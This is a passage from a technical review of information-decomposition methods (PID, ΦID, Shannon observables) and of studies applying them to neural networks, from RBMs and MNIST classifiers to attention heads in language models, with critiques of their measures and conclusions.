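Here Π(α) is the amount of information in one PID term, and m(α) is the smallest number of neurons that provides it. For example, information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together has m = 1. C ranges from 1, when every piece of information is available from some single neuron, to the number of neurons in the layer, when all of the information requires the whole layer. In a pair, only synergy requires both neurons, so C = 1 + S/I. The normalised synergy of about 0.2 in the trained RBMs therefore corresponds to a complexity of about 1.2.

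The complexity values depend on the redundancy measure. Ehrlich and colleagues used one based on the possibilities that several sources all rule out. For four equally likely labels stored as two binary digits, their measure gives a complexity of 1.21, while I_min gives 1.5. For XOR with two on-off neurons, their measure gives 1.415 and I_min gives 2. Their XOR value is lower because their measure allows negative parts and gives XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits.

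Their MNIST network had seven layers, three of which contained only five neurons. In the main experiment, each neuron could take eight values during both training and analysis. Over 20 runs, the networks averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Complexity fell during training and was lower in each successive five-neuron layer.

The researchers then changed the output code, so that the network had to give the digit as a binary number instead of switching on one of ten output neurons. Complexity now rose briefly after about ten epochs, then fell and ended below 1.46, the complexity of the binary code. The simpler hidden representation was therefore not just a copy of the output code.

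For CIFAR10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, they used a larger network with three convolutional layers and analysed two five-neuron layers near its end. Complexity rose slightly at first but stayed roughly level until about the tenth epoch, then fell close to 1. Accuracy was 99.9% on the training images but only 68.9% on the test images, so low complexity does not guarantee good performance on new images.

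For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues recommend combining neurons into larger sources instead of leaving some out. If each source contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the calculated value and d times that value. They combined the ten neurons of one MNIST layer into five pairs and again found that complexity fell during training. With hundreds of neurons, though, d becomes so large that this range is too wide to be very informative.

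Two other methods gave partial support. A measure by Reing and colleagues, which also estimates how many neurons the information involves, fell only in the first epochs and then fluctuated at a fairly high level. The number of dimensions needed to describe the layers' activity also fell over training. Neither measure decreased consistently from one layer to the next.

The whole-layer study and the 2017 study both found that training changes how neurons divide information about the label, and that single neurons provide most of it by the end. But representational complexity cannot distinguish redundant from unique information, because one neuron is enough to obtain either. Its fall therefore does not confirm that the RBMs shifted from redundant to unique information.

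Early in training, Ehrlich and colleagues found high complexity, whereas Tax, Mediano and Shanahan found mostly redundancy in their pairs of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues take their result as evidence that pairs miss important interactions. Missed interactions could explain the difference, but so could the studies' different redundancy measures, networks or timescales. The RBMs passed through both phases in about one epoch, whereas the MNIST classifiers trained for 100,000 epochs.

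Ehrlich and colleagues also propose a second measure for future work, the average multiplicity of information, which would be a more direct test. It counts the alternative sources of each piece of information. For a pair of neurons it equals 1 + R/I, so it falls exactly when the redundant share, R/I, falls. Tracking it in the five-neuron layers would show whether whole layers lose redundancy as the RBM pairs did.

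## How the method continued in Mediano's later work

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan had an obvious target in the digit label, but a resting brain has no such label, so researchers usually ask how the present state of its parts predicts their next state. That question has several sources and several targets, while PID allows only one target. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues proposed an extension that allows several, called integrated information decomposition (ΦID), in *Beyond integrated information* (2019). They developed it further in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), and *PNAS* published the final version in September 2025 as *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*.

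### Sixteen terms

Take two units with present states X1 and X2 and next states X1′ and X2′. ΦID decomposes the information that the present carries about the future:

I(X1, X2; X1′, X2′)

Ordinary PID can show how the two present states supply this information, but it treats the future as one block, so it can't show where the information goes. ΦID applies the four PID categories (redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 and synergistic) to both the present and the future, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. For example, U1→U2 is information that moves from unit 1 to unit 2, and S→S is information that only the two units together hold, both now and one step later.

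Ordinary mutual information supplies nine equations, because the source can be unit 1, unit 2 or both, and so can the target. A PID redundancy measure, applied from present to future and from future to present, supplies six more. The sixteenth quantity is the information that both units share at both times, and researchers have to define it themselves. The dispute over redundancy measures therefore also applies to ΦID.

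The 2025 version uses Adam Barrett's measure I_MMI, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. I_min instead compares the sources one target value at a time. I_MMI gives the largest redundancy possible without a negative unique part, and therefore also the largest synergy. It never assigns unique information to the less informative source. For the two neurons that detect a and b, it gives 0.811 bits of redundancy, 0.689 bits of synergy and no unique information, so two neurons that specialise in different digits can look entirely unspecialised.

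ΦID takes the first part of its name from integrated information, a quantity that some neuroscientists link to consciousness. It is meant to capture how far a system's future depends on interactions between its parts. One version subtracts what each part predicts about itself from what the whole predicts:

Φ = I(X1, X2; X1′, X2′) − I(X1; X1′) − I(X2; X2′)

In ΦID terms, this Φ is the sum of the seven terms that involve synergy at either end and the two transfers between units, minus R→R, which both single-unit terms contain. This subtraction can make Φ negative. If two units hold the same random bit and never change it, their joint state gives 1 bit of information about their future, and each unit's state gives 1 bit about its own future, so Φ is 1 − 2 = −1. Mediano and colleagues add R→R back, which gives zero in this example. In their whole-brain simulation, the original Φ dipped, often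 below zero, at the coupling strength that best matches recordings from awake people, while the corrected version peaked there.

They also describe three systems that Φ alone cannot distinguish, because it is exactly 1 bit in each. In the first, unit 2 copies unit 1's previous state (U1→U2). In the second, unit 1 takes the XOR of both previous states (S→U1). In the third, both units change at random but preserve whether their states match (S→S), so neither unit predicts anything alone.

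Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) applied ΦID to the human brain in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. They found more synergy in frontal and parietal association areas, which combine information from several senses, and more redundancy in areas that handle sensation and movement. They also found more synergy in human brains than in other primates' brains.

### Small networks with several tasks

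In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues, with Mediano as senior author, used artificial networks to investigate why a brain region would become synergistic. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. As in the 2017 study, they decomposed the information in pairs of neurons and averaged over pairs, but the target was the joint state of the next layer rather than a label. Their main figures use I_MMI. For all but the last set of tasks, they repeated the analyses with I_min, using the same formulas as Tax and colleagues.

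Proca and colleagues trained their simplest networks to compute either COPY, which returns the first of two input bits, or XOR. They trained some of these networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout increased the redundant share of information in the hidden layers for both rules. It also reduced the information that COPY networks took from the irrelevant second bit.

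The researchers then removed neurons from trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Starting with the most synergistic neurons harmed performance more, especially in XOR networks. After training with dropout, COPY networks could lose more than half their neurons before performance suffered, but XOR networks still failed quickly when the most synergistic neurons were removed first.

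This test does not separate synergy from the amount of information a neuron carries. The networks used neurons that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. A neuron that outputs zero for every input carries no information and has no synergy with any partner, so it ranks as least synergistic, and removing it changes nothing. Proca and colleagues acknowledge that synergistic neurons may simply encode more information. Comparing neurons that carry equal information but differ in synergy would separate the two effects.

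The next experiments used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent stood on a platform between two pits, one of which held a reward. Walls and cardboard boxes around the agent represented zeros and ones, and a logical rule applied to them determined which pit held the reward. Synergy rose when agents moved from two-bit XOR to three-bit XOR, which gave them another input to combine, although they never fully mastered the harder rule. When the platform became longer but the rule stayed the same, agents learned the task and synergy did not rise significantly.

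The last tasks came from NeuroGym, a collection modelled on neuroscience experiments. Recurrent networks with ten hidden neurons had to report which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through one of two input channels, and in some tasks the other channel carried signals the network had to ignore. Proca and colleagues trained each network on two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. If both tasks used the same channel, the training order made little difference. If they used different channels, networks trained on one task after the other partly forgot the first, while mixed training gave higher accuracy and more synergy. Among networks with mixed training, those that used both channels had more synergy than those that used one.

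Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy supports the integration of different kinds of input, but a network that keeps its inputs entirely separate can give the same result. Suppose all ten neurons hold the same random bit from channel A, and the next layer preserves it. Every pair is fully redundant and synergy is zero. Now suppose five neurons hold a bit from A and the other five hold an independent bit from B, and the next layer preserves both bits without any neuron combining them. For the 25 pairs that span the channels, the target is a copy of two independent bits, for which I_min and I_MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The average synergistic share across all pairs therefore rises from zero to 28%.

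The Bertschinger measure would count all the information in those 25 pairs as unique, so it could distinguish separation from integration. This objection applies less to the XOR results, because no network can solve XOR without combining its inputs.

### Large networks without a redundancy measure

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, proposed a way around both the choice of measure and the explosion in the number of PID terms. The paper, which Mediano co-wrote, first called these quantities "Shannon invariants". They are averages over the whole decomposition that depend only on ordinary mutual information. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that can each supply a typical piece of information:

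r = Σ I(Xi; Y) / I(X1, …, Xn; Y)

The average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose individual loss would make a typical piece of information unavailable:

v = Σ I(Xi; Y | all other sources) / I(X1, …, Xn; Y)

If three sources are copies of the target, r is 3 and v is 0. If the target is the XOR of three random bits, r is 0 and v is 3. The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of sources, although estimating the information in a large group is still difficult.

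These averages do not require a choice of measure, but they give less detail. For a pair, r = 1 + (R − S)/I and v = 1 − (R − S)/I, where I is the pair's total information. Both depend on the difference between redundancy (R) and synergy (S), which the data determine whatever the measure. A pair with only unique information has r = v = 1, and so does a pair with equal redundancy and synergy, so the averages could not show the growth of unique information that Tax and colleagues reported.

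Gutknecht and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and tracked three hidden layers of five neurons. The degree of redundancy (r) rose sharply in the first epoch, then dipped and rose again in the two deeper layers. Vulnerability fell during training. In the average RBM pair, by contrast, redundancy exceeded synergy early in training but not later, so r must have fallen to about 1 or below. That contrast holds under any redundancy measure, but it may come from differences between the networks, since the classifiers had to pass everything about the digit through five neurons and trained for 10,000 epochs.

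Silencing one random neuron of a layer at each training step cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and barely affected accuracy. Removing one neuron from these layers after training reduced test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks. In the ordinary networks, a neuron's contribution to vulnerability predicted the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 removal experiment, because a neuron's contribution is the information about the digit that is lost when that neuron is removed.

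The researchers also analysed an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 sources in one layer, compared with groups of twelve in the 2017 study. In brain recordings from 54 adults, they found that the information each region received from the others was highly redundant, with an average r of 2.88. This is compatible with a synergistic core, because a region can have more synergy than other regions and still receive mostly redundant information.

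### The middle layers of language models

In January 2026, Shanahan and Mediano returned to artificial networks together in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). The team applied the brain study's methods to open language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their units were mostly attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier parts of a text. For DeepSeek, they used "experts", subnetworks that the model activates only a few at a time.

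The models answered prompts that ranged from grammar corrections to short stories. The researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector for each of 100 generated tokens (words or parts of words). They calculated S→S and R→R for every pair of heads and averaged each head's values over all its pairs. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

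Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the brain, where synergy is highest in areas far from the senses and muscles. To find out whether the pattern comes from learning, they examined checkpoints saved throughout the training of Pythia-1B. The pattern was absent from the earliest checkpoints and emerged gradually, which rules out the architecture alone as the cause, at least for this model.

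As in the brain study, the network of synergistic links had short paths between its members, while the network of redundant links formed clusters.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. The researchers also added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads with the highest synergy and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant ones. These experiments show that the ranking identifies important heads, but not that synergy makes them important, because heads in the middle layers also tend to rank higher and the random heads came from anywhere in the model. Comparing heads with high and low synergy in the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of layer.

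In the training experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues updated only the most synergistic half, the most redundant half, or a random half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems it attempts, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so a value of 5 can reflect very consistent runs as well as a large gain.

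The researchers ran each condition five times and reported the best checkpoint from each run. With so few runs, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a simple t-test. The advantage over redundant heads is therefore well supported, but the advantage over random heads is much less so.

With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the three halves did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that this method encourages memorisation, which any part of the model can support, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. They did not test this directly. They tested both methods on the same benchmark but used different training data, and the reinforcement learning problems came from the benchmark's own training set.

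Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large part of a model's parameters, and that the length of a vector is a crude summary of a head's output. Vectors of the same length can carry completely different information. They also note that they tested selective training only in fine-tuning and wrote their own small set of prompts.

Another problem is that S→S can be positive even when units never interact. Suppose two units each keep their own random bit. The decomposition should then contain two bits of unique information, each staying in its own unit. But their joint future is again a copy of two independent bits, so I_min, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give as their redundancy measure, gives 1 bit of shared information. Solving the sixteen equations then gives 2 bits of S→S and none of R→R, with negative terms elsewhere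 to keep the total at 2 bits. I_MMI gives the same result.

Two heads could therefore rank as highly synergistic because each one's activity predicts its own future and is unrelated to the other's. The middle layers may contain many such heads. One could test this by pairing a head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt, which removes any interaction but preserves each head's own regularities. If the middle layers still ranked as the most synergistic, the pattern would not be evidence of integration.

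Mediano's group has since proposed a version of ΦID that handles this case. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) define synergy first and derive redundancy from it. They measure how far a system's behaviour lies from the closest combination of simpler models, each of which leaves out some of the links between sources and targets. In their tests, two bits that change independently produce only unique information that stays in place. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the language-model analysis using this method.

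### What the 2017 paper foreshadowed

The three studies of artificial networks that use PID or ΦID all average over pairs, but they ask about different targets:

| | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 20 to 500 on-off neurons | Layers of ten neurons | Attention heads or experts |
| Target | Digit label | State of the next layer or next time step | The same pair's next state |
| Measure | I_min | I_MMI, mostly repeated with I_min | ΦID with I_min |
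| Group size | Pairs, and groups of up to 12 | Pairs, with whole layers as a check | Pairs |
| Interventions | None | Dropout, removal of neurons, task order | Removal, added noise, selective training |

"Synergy" in the 2017 column is information about the right answer, while in the other two columns it is information about the network's own activity, which may or may not matter for the task. A rise in one kind therefore does not confirm a rise in the other.

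Mediano co-wrote all three studies, and Shanahan co-wrote the first and last. Proca and colleagues reuse the 2017 formulas for the redundancy and synergy of a group. They also cite the 2017 paper's observation that synergy is more prevalent in small groups as a reason for analysing pairs. That inference is weak because the 2017 figures for different group sizes are not directly comparable. The 2021 ΦID preprint cites the paper as an example of PID applied to artificial networks, and Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano include it in a list of applications.

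Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work, including the 2017 paper, showed learned representations moving "from redundancy to synergy during training". Synergy did rise in the 2017 networks, but unique information, not synergy, overtook redundancy, and Tax and colleagues interpreted the change as specialisation. The 2026 paper instead presents the change as a move towards cooperation between neurons, a description that fits the later research better than the original result.

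The 2017 paper does not discuss consciousness, emergence or integrated information, but Mediano and Shanahan had already studied integrated information in *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, written with Farah in 2016. ΦID continues that work at least as directly as it continues the study of RBMs. None of the later network studies tracked unique information during training, so they neither confirm nor contradict the change that Tax and colleagues considered their main result.
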